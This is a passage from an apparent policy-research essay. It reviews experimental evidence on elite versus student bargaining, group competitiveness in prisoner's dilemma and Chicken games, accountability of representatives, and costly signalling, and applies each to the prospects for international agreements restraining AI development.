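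Guntermann and Lenz found that elites reacted differently from the public to 43 percent of the 28 treatments that had an effect on the public, and to 63 percent of the 30 that had an effect on elites. I would not treat either number as the true rate. Small samples sometimes show large effects by chance, and choosing treatments because they had a large effect in one group favors those chance results, which makes the gap between the groups look bigger. Guntermann and Lenz also consider so few treatments insufficient for strong conclusions. The evidence is consistent with elites reacting like everyone else in most cases, and also with their reacting differently in about half of the cases where anyone reacts.

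Kertzer also compared elite and public opinion on foreign policy, using American surveys from 1975 to 2018 that asked both groups matching questions. The two groups' answers rose and fell together from question to question. A correlation of 1 would mean they moved in perfect step, and the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 before he adjusted for demographic characteristics and from 0.76 to 0.90 afterward. Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 among untreated participants in the experiments.

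A high correlation means that the two groups favor the same policies relative to others, but it would still be 1 if elites were exactly 10 points more supportive of every treaty. However, given the effect of the adjustment, some of the differences that people attribute to being an official probably come from officials' age, sex or education. The same may be true in LeVeck and colleagues' experiment, where the elites were 76 percent male and thirty years older than most students.

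### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would follow people through their careers. Researchers could have everyone who joins a foreign ministry in a given year play the ultimatum game, then test them again every five years, even if they leave. If diplomats learn to ask for more, their individual demands should rise over time, but if soft bargainers drop out, those who stay should have demanded more from the start than those who left. Tracking doctors or engineers who joined their professions at the same time would show whether demands also rise with age in other well-paid careers.

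A quicker alternative to a twenty-year study would compare experienced negotiators with people of the same age, sex, income and education who have never negotiated for a living. Everyone would play for the same stakes and get the same description of the other player. If the gap in demands persisted, age and income could not explain it, although selection into the job still could.

Such a study would need a larger sample than most experiments on elites have had. Since demands vary by about $17 from person to person, researchers would need about 125 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a $6 gap like the one between elites and students. For a $4 gap, like the one between elites and online workers, they would need about 280 in each group. Hafner-Burton and her coauthors recruited their elites slowly, so several research groups would probably have to pool their contacts.

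Researchers should also have elites play against people unlike themselves. An American official could bargain with a Chinese official, and then with another American, without either player knowing the other's name. If officials do well with people from their own country but often fail with those from the other, differing expectations would be a bigger obstacle than selfishness.

None of this would show whether officials keep agreements when they could profit by breaking them. To test that, officials would have to play a repeated dilemma, ideally the version in which cheating becomes more likely to produce a decisive lead over time. If experienced negotiators started defecting earlier than students playing the same game, that would be the first direct evidence from this kind of game that elites fit the theory better than students. If they cooperated for longer, the students' results would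 overstate how quickly an agreement between governments unravels, at least as far as that depends on the negotiators' own inclinations.

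## Do groups and their representatives compete harder than individuals?

The officials in the bargaining games decided alone and for themselves. In talks on AI, a delegation would work out its position together, and its representative would answer to a government. Psychologists have compared individuals with groups in the prisoner's dilemma since at least the 1980s, and generally find that groups facing groups compete more than individuals facing individuals, which they call the discontinuity effect. If it holds for governments, games between individuals make AI agreements look easier to keep than they are.

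### The standard experiment

Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues conducted much of the research on this question. Participants play a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game, either one against one or group against group, often with three people in each group. Group members discuss the game and settle on one choice. Experimenters can triple the payoffs for a three-person group, so that each member stands to earn what a lone player would.

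*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of groups with individuals and found that groups were generally more competitive. Four conditions independently affected the size of the gap. It was smaller when the experimenter made the opponent reciprocate than when the opponent played freely or always cooperated. It was larger when group members decided jointly instead of separately, when participants could talk freely, and when the two sides' interests conflicted severely.

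Three of these four conditions are bad for AI negotiations. Delegations decide jointly, they talk to each other at length, and a technology that might give one side a decisive lead creates a very severe conflict of interest. The fourth condition, reciprocity, is more hopeful because it shrinks the gap between groups and individuals, and two governments that watch each other for years and answer each move in kind come closer to meeting it.

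Making the delegation smaller would probably not make negotiations more cooperative. In *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions* (McGlynn, Harding and colleagues, 2009), 487 students each played ten rounds against either another individual or a group of two to eight people. Play between two individuals was more cooperative than play between an individual and a group, but the size of the group made no difference, even for pairs. Before anyone had made a move, individuals expected less cooperation from groups, and groups expected less from individuals.

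### Fear and greed

Most explanations of the effect cite two motives, greed and fear. Greed is the wish to profit from the other side's cooperation, and fear is the worry that the other side will profit from yours. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, greed leads a player to defect to get 5 instead of 3, and fear leads a player to defect to get 1 instead of 0. Groups may be greedier because their members can hide behind one another, encourage one another and tell themselves that loyalty requires getting the most for their side. Groups may also be more fearful because people learn to expect groups to be aggressive and deceitful.

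In the ordinary game, both fearful and greedy players defect, so researchers have to change the game to tell them apart. Players soon have little to fear from an opponent who always cooperates, so if fear alone explained why groups compete harder than individuals, the gap should be small against such an opponent. Wildschut and colleagues found that it was larger than against an opponent who reciprocates, which suggests that groups exploit a consistently cooperative opponent more than individuals do.

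There is also evidence that fear of the other group increases competition. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* (2007), sets of three people faced other sets of three, and the experimenters varied which sets had to act by majority vote. Competition was lowest when neither side voted and higher when only one did, with no detectable difference between the two sides. People who chose for themselves therefore competed more when the other side acted as a group. Competition was highest when both sides acted as groups, as governments usually do.

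A game with more than two choices separates the motives further, because players can refuse to cooperate without competing. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization* (Insko, Kirchner and colleagues, 2005) used a game with three choices. Changing how trustworthy the opponent seemed affected how often both groups and individuals cooperated, but not how often they competed. Perhaps participants felt it was unfair to exploit someone trustworthy.

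In their second experiment, Insko and colleagues led participants to see the two sides as belonging to the same category. Both groups and individuals then cooperated more. Groups, but not individuals, also competed more. They could do more of both because they chose the third option less often. Insko and colleagues call this the paradox of expected cooperation. A group that expects the other side to cooperate has less reason to protect itself and more to gain from cheating.

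The paradox complicates the common hope that building trust between rivals will make an agreement easier to keep. An exchange of visits between AI laboratories might reassure a government that was afraid of being cheated, but it might also persuade an ambitious government that the other side wouldn't notice a secret program. Trust is safer when it comes with some ability to detect and respond to violations, since groups behave most like individuals when their actions are reciprocated.

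### When mutual competition is ruinous

The prisoner's dilemma makes competing the better reply even to a rival who competes. Some conflicts are different, because a fight between two determined sides is the worst outcome for both. Game theorists model these with the game of Chicken, named after two drivers who speed toward each other to see who will swerve. These payoffs are an example:

| | B holds back | B competes |
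|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A competes** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B competes, A gets 1 for holding back and 0 for competing, so A should hold back. If B holds back, A gains by competing. Each side therefore wants to convince the other that it will compete.

*Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes* (Wolf, Insko and colleagues, 2008) compared groups and individuals in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and two games in which the players do best by coordinating, like a couple who want to go out together but prefer different places. Groups competed more than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken. In the coordination games, both groups and individuals took turns getting their preferred outcome. The players in those games still thought of themselves as two groups, so a sense of "us and them" was not enough to make them compete.

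In a second experiment, Wolf and colleagues used two versions of Chicken that differed in how much both sides lost if both competed. When those losses were very large, groups cared less about coming out ahead and competed no more than individuals did. The researchers relate this to the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which holds that nuclear powers avoid war because neither could survive one.

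Whether an AI race is more like Chicken or the prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the race is. In the invented example where a catastrophe is worth −300 to each side, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because an even race is worth −20 and waiting while the rival deploys is worth −60. Suppose that both rivals skip safety tests to save time, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 40, and that each side then has a 30 percent chance of winning. Racing is now worth 30 − 120 = −90, so each side would rather let the other deploy, and the game has become Chicken.

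Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that delegations would be no more reckless than individuals if mutual racing were bad enough and both sides knew it. Their players could see the payoffs from mutual competition in a table, but governments have to estimate them. Officials who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe would still be playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which groups compete harder than individuals.

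### What discussion does to a group

Discussion can tilt a group toward competing in the prisoner's dilemma. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015) summarizes a study in which Morgan and Tindale asked the members of three-person groups for their own preferences and then had each group reach a joint decision. Groups competed 91 percent of the time when two of the three members wanted to compete, but cooperated only 48 percent of the time when two of the three wanted to cooperate.

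Because of this asymmetry, most groups can compete even when most people would cooperate if they decided alone. Suppose 60 percent of people would cooperate alone, and groups of three form at random. About 22 percent of groups would have three cooperators, 43 percent two, 29 percent one and 6 percent none. If unanimous groups follow their members' wishes and the others behave as in Morgan and Tindale's experiment, about 45 percent of groups would cooperate.

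Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, in *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found a case where the opposite happened. Their players, mostly students, decided whether to pay 45 points for protection against a larger loss. If both sides paid, neither faced further risk. If neither paid, each had a 52 percent chance of losing 100. If only one side paid, it still had a 20 percent chance of losing another 100, and the other side had a 40 percent chance of losing 100. A second version removed the uncertainty by charging each player the average loss. This made the game a prisoner's dilemma in which each side lost 45 if both cooperated and 52 if both defected, while a lone cooperator lost 65 and a lone defector lost 40.

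Players faced the same opponent for ten rounds and then moved on to a new one. The table gives the share of cooperative choices.

| | Certain losses | Uncertain losses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 78% | 22% |
| Groups of three | 32% | 52% |

When losses were certain, groups cooperated much less than individuals, as usual. When losses were uncertain, groups cooperated more than individuals. Most of this reversal came from the individuals, whose cooperation fell by 56 points, while groups' cooperation rose by 20. Other researchers had already found that individuals are slower to learn to cooperate when the results of their choices are partly random. The samples were also small, with 22 individuals and 16 groups in the game with certain losses.

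In recorded discussions of the game with certain losses, 13 of the 14 groups accepted every proposal to defect for a higher profit. Half of the groups had at least one member who realized that defecting paid more in any single round, and that member could easily prove it to the others. With uncertain losses, only 17 percent of groups had such a member, and 11 of the 30 recorded groups rejected at least one proposal to defect. Most of the rejections were about risk.

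The persuasive members in the first game did not give very good advice, because defection is the best choice in a single round but not necessarily in a longer relationship. Over ten rounds, two groups that always defected lost 520 points each, while two that always cooperated would have lost 450 each. Compared with constant defection, cooperating until betrayed would have gained a group 58 points against a partner who reciprocated and lost it 13 against one who never did, so it was worth trying if the chance of reciprocation was above 18 percent. That is almost the same threshold as in Embrey and colleagues' easy eight-round game.

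Gong and colleagues suggest two reasons why groups were more cooperative under uncertainty. A member who talked the others into a gamble would feel guilty and be blamed if it failed. When it isn't obvious which choice is smart, people in front of others may also prefer to seem nice. They acknowledge that their data can neither confirm nor refute these explanations.

If fear of blame matters, a cabinet's choice will depend on which option looks riskier. In this game, cooperating was the safe choice because paying for protection reduced a player's own risk whatever the other side did. Ministers who worry most about an AI catastrophe might also see restraint as safe, and they would not want to be blamed for urging a race that ended in disaster. But ministers who worry most about falling behind China would see restraint as the riskier option, so the same fear would push them to race.

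Discussion also helped cooperation in open-ended games. *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2023) compared individuals with teams of two when each side could see the other's moves. Teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals, and their cooperation was more stable. To find out why, the researchers also tested pairs in which one member made all the decisions without input from the other. An earlier manuscript of the study, *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in IRPD Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2022), reports that these players behaved much like individuals. Having a partner who shared the results made little difference by itself, so the improvement came mainly from talking and deciding together.

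These findings may differ because discussion helps a group act on whichever argument is easiest to make. In a single round, or in Gong and colleagues' game in which losses are certain, someone can show in a sentence that defecting pays more. In an open-ended game, a teammate can point out that defecting now will lead to larger losses later. This is a conjecture, because the experiments differ in group size and game length. If it is right, a delegation that thinks of an AI treaty as a long relationship would keep it at least as well as a lone negotiator, but one that expects a single breakthrough to decide the contest would be quicker to break it.

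Talking with the other side can also remove the gap, at least in repeated games. In *Cooperation through communication*, Kagel (2018) let opponents talk freely in games with a known last round. In the first round, 95 to 100 percent of both individuals and two-person teams cooperated. This seems to conflict with Wildschut and colleagues' finding that free communication widens the gap, but repetition may explain the difference, since a promise is worth more when the players will meet again. Kagel's players mostly discussed how much both sides could earn and said little about punishment. When someone defected early, restoring cooperation usually required compensating the injured side. A treaty could provide for this, for example by having a country that exceeded a computing limit accept a lower limit the following year.

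### One person acting for others

Much of the research concerns groups that decide together, but a negotiator often meets the other side alone and explains her choices at home afterward. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* describes an experiment on this situation with 236 female undergraduates at the University of Southampton. Each sat in a separate cubicle and was paired with someone on the other side of the room. Some played for themselves, and others belonged to groups of three that would share their earnings equally, though each member made her own choice. Every player had a minute to think, a minute to talk to her opponent by video and a minute to decide. Half expected to meet the others on their side afterward and discuss their decisions, and half expected their decisions to stay anonymous. The table gives the share who competed.

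| | Playing for herself | Playing for a group |
|---|---|---|
| Decision stays private | 17% | 26% |
| Own side will learn the decision | 14% | 50% |

Group members competed clearly more than individuals only when they expected to answer for their choices. The difference in how accountability affected group members and individuals was statistically significant in the main analysis but fell just short in an alternative one, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution. Each player made only one decision, and everyone received £1 whatever they chose, although they did not know this beforehand.

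Group members' reasons fit the fear-and-greed account. They trusted the other side less than individuals did and cared more about out-earning it, but they did not care noticeably more about their own earnings. About half thought their teammates wanted them to compete, whether or not the decision was private, but this belief predicted their choices only when they expected to face those teammates.

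Group members may have overestimated how competitive their teammates were. Those who decided privately expected, on average, that 57 percent of the others on their side would compete, but only 26 percent of the members in that condition did. A negotiator who overestimates how tough her own side wants her to be could turn down an agreement that her colleagues would have welcomed. LeVeck and colleagues had left open whether an audience would make bargainers want to look tough or fair. In this experiment, an audience from their own side made people tougher.

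Pinter, Insko and colleagues (2007), in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, also found that group leaders competed more than individuals when they had to answer to their group. In a second experiment, guilt-prone leaders who did not have to answer to anyone were less competitive than accountable leaders and did not differ significantly from individuals. In Insko and colleagues' experiment with shared categories, however, groups' extra tendency to compete was stronger among people prone to guilt. Such people may feel guilty about letting down their own side or about cheating the other, depending on who is watching.

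Representatives also cope worse with accidents than individuals do. Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues (2017), in *Coping with noise in social dilemmas*, had 294 students in Amsterdam play 35 rounds, without telling them how many there would be. In each round, a player had ten coins and could give any number to the other player, for whom each coin was worth twice as much. Some students played for themselves and others represented a university team. The opponent was really a computer that started by giving six coins and then copied the player's last gift. In half the games, the computer took three coins from one side's gift every fourth round. Players knew that such errors could happen, but not when one had affected a gift they received.

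An error of this kind spreads when both sides reciprocate. If a gift of six arrives as three, the receiver gives three, the other side answers with three, and both stay there until someone gives more than they got. Without errors, representatives and individuals gave almost the same, 6.15 and 6.13 coins on average after the first round. With errors, representatives gave 4.96 and individuals 5.81. Errors reduced giving more among representatives than among individuals, but this difference was just short of significance over the whole game. It was significant in the rounds immediately after an error in the other side's gift, when representatives gave 4.29 coins and individuals 5.39.

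The difference came from fear more than greed. Greed would have made representatives especially reluctant to make up for errors in their own gifts, and the evidence for that was inconclusive. Representatives also saw the other player as more selfish than individuals did, although both played against the same program. In the experiments by Fudenberg and others, individuals adapted to errors by forgiving one or two bad results. These findings suggest that people acting for a group forgive less. AI agreements would produce many ambiguous events, such as an unexplained rise in a data center's power use, so inspectors who could quickly establish what had happened would be more useful to two suspicious delegations than to two individuals.

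Reinders Folmer and colleagues think that representatives with more autonomy might cooperate better. That would favor private talks, in which negotiators can explore a compromise before anyone at home can object. But the home government still has to accept the result, so secrecy could only delay the pressure. The effect of accountability may also depend on culture. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* cites a 1999 bargaining experiment by Gelfand and Realo, in which having to answer to a group made representatives more competitive if they had individualistic values and more cooperative if they had collectivist ones. Accountability could therefore push an American and a Chinese negotiator in opposite directions, if their values differ in that way.

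### Voters and selfish representatives

The researchers assigned the representatives in these experiments their roles. Leaders who depend on elections also have to please voters, and *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) studies this pressure in a game about climate change. In the simplest version, six people started with €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the total reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it did not, there was a 90 percent chance that they lost everything. In another version, 18 people formed six countries of three, and one representative paid from each country's combined €120 toward a target of €360. The study had 630 students, and each group played the game three times.

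In the first game, the computer picked the representatives at random. In that game, 33 percent of groups with representatives reached the target, compared with 60 percent of groups of six who played for themselves. With 15 groups of each kind, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The groups with representatives also contributed significantly less relative to the target, which is stronger evidence that acting for others made people stingier.

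After each of the first two games, the countries could re-elect their representative or choose another. Representatives re-elected after the first game had contributed less than those who lost. In most groups, members could also write election pledges that only their own country could read. The winners of the election after the second game were more likely than the average player to have pledged less than a fair share. Players tended to vote for candidates whose pledges resembled their own. Those who made selfish pledges gave 71 percent of their votes to selfish candidates, and those who made fair pledges gave 79 percent to fair ones. Representatives largely kept their pledges.

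Surprisingly, the groups often reached the target despite their selfish players. Across all versions of the game, they succeeded more often from one game to the next, as the fair players raised their contributions and the selfish ones did not. By the third game, fair representatives made up the whole shortfall in 10 of 15 groups. The selfish players earned the most. Milinski and colleagues describe them as extortioners, who contribute less than their share but leave the others better off making up the difference than letting everyone lose.

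The climate game is a better model of an AI agreement in which several countries each contribute to a common level of safety, for example by paying for inspections or research, than of a limit on dangerous systems. If one country builds a system that could cause a catastrophe, its rival can't make up for it by building even less. Extortion under such a limit would mean demanding a more generous limit for oneself. It would work only if the rival preferred an unequal treaty to none, and many of the elites LeVeck and colleagues studied might prefer no treaty.

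### Testing real delegations

The participants in these experiments were almost all students, and their groups usually existed for about an hour. They had no superiors, no written instructions and no history with the other side. Professional diplomats might be better than students at separating their own views from what they think their superiors want, or their careers might have taught them to put their own side first. Officials also answer to people who can end their careers, which is much stronger accountability than an awkward conversation after an experiment.

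A direct test would randomly assign officials to play alone or in delegations of three, using an open-ended dilemma in which cooperation can be in a player's interest. Some delegations would know that colleagues at home would see a record of their choices, and others would know that the record would stay secret. The experimenters would also introduce occasional errors, as Reinders Folmer and colleagues did. They could learn how each delegation planned to respond to errors by using the method in *Individual versus Group Choices of Repeated Game Strategies* (Cason and Mui 2018), where players chose complete strategies from a long list for a game in which random events could reverse a move. If a delegation chose a strategy that does not retaliate after the first bad result, the experimenters would know it planned to forgive, even if no error occurred.

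Finding enough officials would be difficult because two delegations of three produce only one independent result. If the gap between delegations and individuals were as wide as it was among the accountable Southampton students, 50 percent against 14, researchers would need about 20 pairs in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, or about 120 officials in delegations and 40 playing alone. If the gap were half as wide, they would need about 650 officials in all, more than six times as many elites as LeVeck and colleagues recruited. Testing accountability with one representative on each side would take only two officials per result. Detecting an effect as large as the Southampton one, 50 percent against 26, would take about 220 officials.

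When delegations defect would be as informative as how often they do. Delegations might start out more suspicious than individuals but later cooperate as much or more, as the experiments with reciprocating opponents and with two-person teams suggest. An AI agreement could then allow for the early suspicion by starting with small commitments that offer little reward for cheating. If accountable delegations still competed harder after dozens of rounds with a partner who reciprocated, the evidence from individuals would overstate how well a treaty would hold.

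## How do observers judge costly signals and resolve?

Delegations that distrust each other can still cooperate if something changes what they believe. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.6, a player should cooperate only if he thinks the other side is more than 50 percent likely to reciprocate. A government that puts the chance at 40 percent will defect, even if its rival intends to keep the agreement.

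A rival's promise is poor evidence of what it will do, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same promise. Quek (2020) explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that a person can't credibly reveal what only she knows if others know she has an incentive to bluff. Promises do sometimes work, and nearly all of Kagel's subjects cooperated in the first round after talking freely. But those subjects had much less to gain by lying than a government that might win a decisive lead in AI.

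The standard remedy is a costly signal, an act whose consequences would deter an insincere or irresolute actor from imitating it. Researchers have mostly studied such signals in threats, where observers judge resolve, meaning willingness to accept losses rather than back down. In an arms agreement, observers judge whether the other side will hold back. The same logic applies to both, but even well-supported findings about threats may be a poor guide to restraint.

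### How far a signal should move a belief

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival sincerely intends to keep a limit on weapons. The rival then makes a gesture that 90 percent of sincere governments would make and 30 percent of insincere ones. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 would be sincere, and 36 of those would make the gesture. Of the 60 insincere rivals, 18 would make it. So 36 of the 54 rivals who made the gesture would be sincere, or 67 percent:

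(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.67.

This calculation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The gesture lifts the government's estimate above the 50 percent it needs to cooperate. If 90 percent of insincere rivals would also make the gesture, it would come from 54 insincere rivals and 36 sincere ones, and the estimate would stay at 40 percent however generous the gesture was.

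Failing to make the gesture is also informative. Only 4 sincere rivals would omit it, compared with 42 insincere ones, so the estimated chance that the rival is sincere would fall to 9 percent. Once observers expect nearly every sincere government to make a gesture, a sincere government that doesn't make it will look insincere.

The starting belief matters as much as the gesture. A more suspicious government that began at 10 percent would reach only 25 percent after the same gesture and should still defect, though both governments would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. A second gesture with the same 90 and 30 percent rates would bring the suspicious government to 50 percent, and a third to 75, but only if each gesture were independent evidence. They probably wouldn't be independent, because a rival willing to fake one gesture would probably fake the next.

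Two governments may also disagree about how often an insincere rival would make the gesture. If the first government thought that 80 percent of insincere rivals would make it, its estimate of the chance that its rival is sincere would rise only from 40 to 43 percent. An observer who barely reacts to a generous act may therefore be biased, or may just think that an insincere rival would lose little by it.

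### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending something now that they can't recover, as when they mobilize troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will face only if they fail to follow through. Fearon's example is audience costs, the punishment that voters and other domestic audiences inflict on a leader who abandons a public commitment.

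The idea of tying hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. After 1945 the United States had to convince others that it would go to war for distant interests. *Introduction* (Reiter 2025), a chapter on tied hands and credibility, describes how Schelling used game theory in the 1950s to find a solution.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows when sinking costs can work as a signal. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8. Two governments that don't trust each other defect forever, which is worth 5 to each. A sincere government that wins its rival's trust gets 15, so trust is worth 10 to it. A government that plans to cheat straight away gets 9, so trust is worth only 4. The sincere government can prove itself by burning any amount between 4 and 10 points, because it would still gain overall and a cheat that copied it would lose.

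Burning money cannot prove sincerity in a single round. Being trusted is worth 2 to a sincere government, which gets 3 instead of 1, and 4 to a cheat, which gets 5 instead of 1. Any payment large enough to deter the cheat would also deter the sincere government. Burning money proves sincerity only if the relationship is worth more to a government that keeps the bargain than to one that breaks it.

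A sincere government has to give up more to prove its good faith when a breach could bring a decisive lead. If a breach has a probability *q* of putting the rival permanently behind, a cheat gains 4 + 16*q* points from being trusted. At a *q* of 0.25 that is 8 points, so a sincere government has to give up more than 8 of the 10 points it hopes to gain. At 0.375 the cheat would also gain 10, so no sacrifice can separate the two. Cooperation also stops being an equilibrium at 0.375, so a government would have to prove its good faith before *q* gets that high.

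Tying hands seems to burden a sincere government less. In the version without a decisive lead, a penalty of more than 4 points would deter cheating, provided someone could impose it. A sincere government would generally avoid the penalty, but might incur it if inspectors wrongly accused it or it had good reason to withdraw.

Threats that tie a leader's hands have a similar drawback. Quek notes Fearon's suggestion that they carry a greater risk of war than sunk costs do, since a leader who can't back down may have to fight. It is also unclear how often audience costs matter. In a 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, quoted by Quek, Marc Trachtenberg found "little evidence" that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

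Real signals usually combine sunk costs with a greater incentive to fight. Mobilizing troops costs money whether or not war follows, and it makes fighting more attractive because it makes victory more likely. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) models both features and finds that leaders can sometimes bluff successfully, which they never do in models where a signal has only one of them. An observer who reasons correctly about a costly mobilization can therefore still be fooled.

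### Refundable costs and installments

Quek argues that Fearon's pair, sinking costs and tying hands, covers only two of four signaling mechanisms. A signaler may bear the cost now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on whether the signaler follows through. The examples involve a government that promises to limit its weapons.

| | Cost is the same whatever the government does | Cost depends on whether it keeps its word |
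|---|---|---|
| **Pays now** | Sunk cost: a nonrefundable fee to an inspection agency | Reducible cost: a deposit that the agency returns after years of compliance |
| **Pays later** | Installment cost: a yearly fee that it can't cancel | Tied hands: a fine for a violation |

An American nuclear base in an allied country involves both sunk and installment costs. Quek puts the cost of building the special facilities for nuclear weapons at existing European air bases at $384 million in all. He estimates that a base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year to maintain, a rough figure that spreads the cost of the whole American arsenal evenly over its warheads. An ally judging America's commitment should care at least as much about whether America will keep paying as about what it has already spent.

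A cost spread over the future should be less convincing than the same cost today. Suppose a government promises ten yearly payments of 1 point, starting next year. If it values a point in any year at 90 percent of a point the year before, the payments are worth 5.9 points to it today instead of 10. If observers also think there is a 10 percent chance each year that it will stop paying, they will value the payments at only 3.7 points. That is below the 4 points needed to deter a cheat in the repeated dilemma, so the promise would not prove that the government isn't a cheat. A cheat would plan to stop paying when it broke the agreement, so a yearly payment is a good signal only if something prevents the government from canceling it.

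Reducible costs appear in crises where leaders prepare for the consequences of a war without improving their chance of winning it. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba and evacuated the families of American personnel at the Guantanamo base. The evacuation did not affect who would win, but it reduced what the United States would lose by fighting, which made its threat to fight more believable. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, one of three reports that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, received just before he decided to propose a peaceful settlement. The other two said that American forces had moved to a higher alert and that Washington was about to intervene, so the case doesn't show how much the hospital report mattered by itself.

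### Receivers who ignore the price

Many things change at once in a real crisis, so *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) used signaling games that controlled what each player knew and stood to gain. Quek randomly gave some senders more resolve than others, and senders could sink a cost when they made a threat. The game had a single separating equilibrium, in which only resolved senders pay and receivers can tell the two types apart by seeing who paid.

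Senders with high resolve were more likely to sink the cost, roughly as the theory predicts. Receivers departed from the theory, because they were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. When the threat cost nothing, 51 percent of receivers gave way in the version Quek ran online and 56 percent in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, although they should have inferred that the sender was probably bluffing.

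This is worse than ordinary suspicion, because the signals were informative and receivers didn't use them. Resolved senders therefore spent money for nothing. To interpret a sunk cost, a receiver must ask why the sender paid and whether a bluffer would have done the same, which takes at least one step of strategic reasoning. Elites reasoned further ahead than students and online workers in LeVeck and colleagues' guessing game, so officials might interpret sunk costs better than Quek's subjects did. This is only a guess, because no officials took part in his games.

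### Threats at three prices

In Quek's later experiments, participants made judgments instead of choices. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults on Mechanical Turk read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. Each person read about one of the four mechanisms, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

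| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs made the threat clearly more believable than a costless one. Tied hands also made it more believable, but the effect was smaller and the statistical evidence weaker. For installment costs, the difference between 0 and 10 could easily be due to chance, which fits the idea that people discount costs a government has yet to incur.

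A cost of 2 did not raise the averages for the first three mechanisms. They were slightly lower than for a free threat, although none of these differences was statistically significant. The respondents may have been sensible, since paying 2 proves nothing if a bluffer would also pay 2 to win a territory. Fearon conjectured that a half-hearted signal can even reveal weakness. For example, if 5 percent of resolved governments and 30 percent of bluffers would choose a small show of force over a large one, an observer who initially saw a 40 percent chance that a government was resolved should lower that estimate to 10 percent after seeing the small one.

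Ignoring a small cost made less sense in the 2016 games, where the cost was also 2 but was enough to separate resolved senders from bluffers. Receivers could have worked that out from the payoffs. People may be judging seriousness by the size of the cost without asking whether it would deter a bluffer.

Only reducible costs worked at both levels. Quek suggests that respondents found it natural for a country to follow through to get its money back. The country's leaders might want to follow through for the same reason if they are averse to losses. If this carries over from threats to promises, a refundable deposit would be more convincing than a fee of the same size.

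The four free threats differ almost only in wording, yet their average ratings run from 3.11 to 4.45. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the gain from the highest cost in every row except the last. Wording alone evidently changed how people judged the threat, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. Ratings for reducible costs rose the most, partly because they started lowest, and at a cost of 10 they were about the same as those for tied hands.

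### Israeli legislators

A survey experiment with people who might actually receive such signals gives the theory more support. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018) compared decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, with members of the public. Respondents read short scenarios in which a threat did or did not come with a costly signal. Sinking costs and tying hands both affected how the two groups judged the other side's resolve.

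*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, a later paper by the same three researchers, also used scenarios, and Quek summarizes it as showing that both kinds of signal can improve credibility. He cites the resemblance between the Israeli leaders and the public as a reason to think that his results from American respondents are informative about elites. That resemblance is a reasonable basis for inferring the direction of the effect among elites, but a weaker one for inferring its size, because people's ratings varied so much with the wording in his experiments.

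These surveys conflict with the 2016 games, where receivers ignored sunk costs, but the tasks differed. Survey respondents are told about the cost and asked directly whether the threat is believable, whereas players in a game have to notice the cost, interpret it and bet money on their interpretation. Governments are in a position more like the players', although they employ analysts to notice such costs. The surveys therefore show that leaders understand the logic when someone lays it out, but not that they apply it in a crisis.

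The Israeli leaders also disagreed with one another about how credible the signals were. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found that the differences followed the leaders' general foreign policy dispositions, not their military or political experience. The Knesset has only 120 seats, so any sample of its members will be small and could miss a modest effect of experience. The result still differs from LeVeck and colleagues' finding that elites with longer careers bargained differently.

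A government that wants others to believe its restraint can't assume that an experienced counterpart will read it correctly. Members of the other side's cabinet start from different beliefs, and an election or a reshuffle could change how the same gesture looks. Someone who began with a 40 percent belief that the restraint was sincere and someone who began at 10 percent would still disagree after seeing the same gesture, even if both used Bayes' rule perfectly. The Israeli result doesn't show whether the leaders differed in their starting beliefs or in how much weight they gave the evidence.

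### Reassuring an ally

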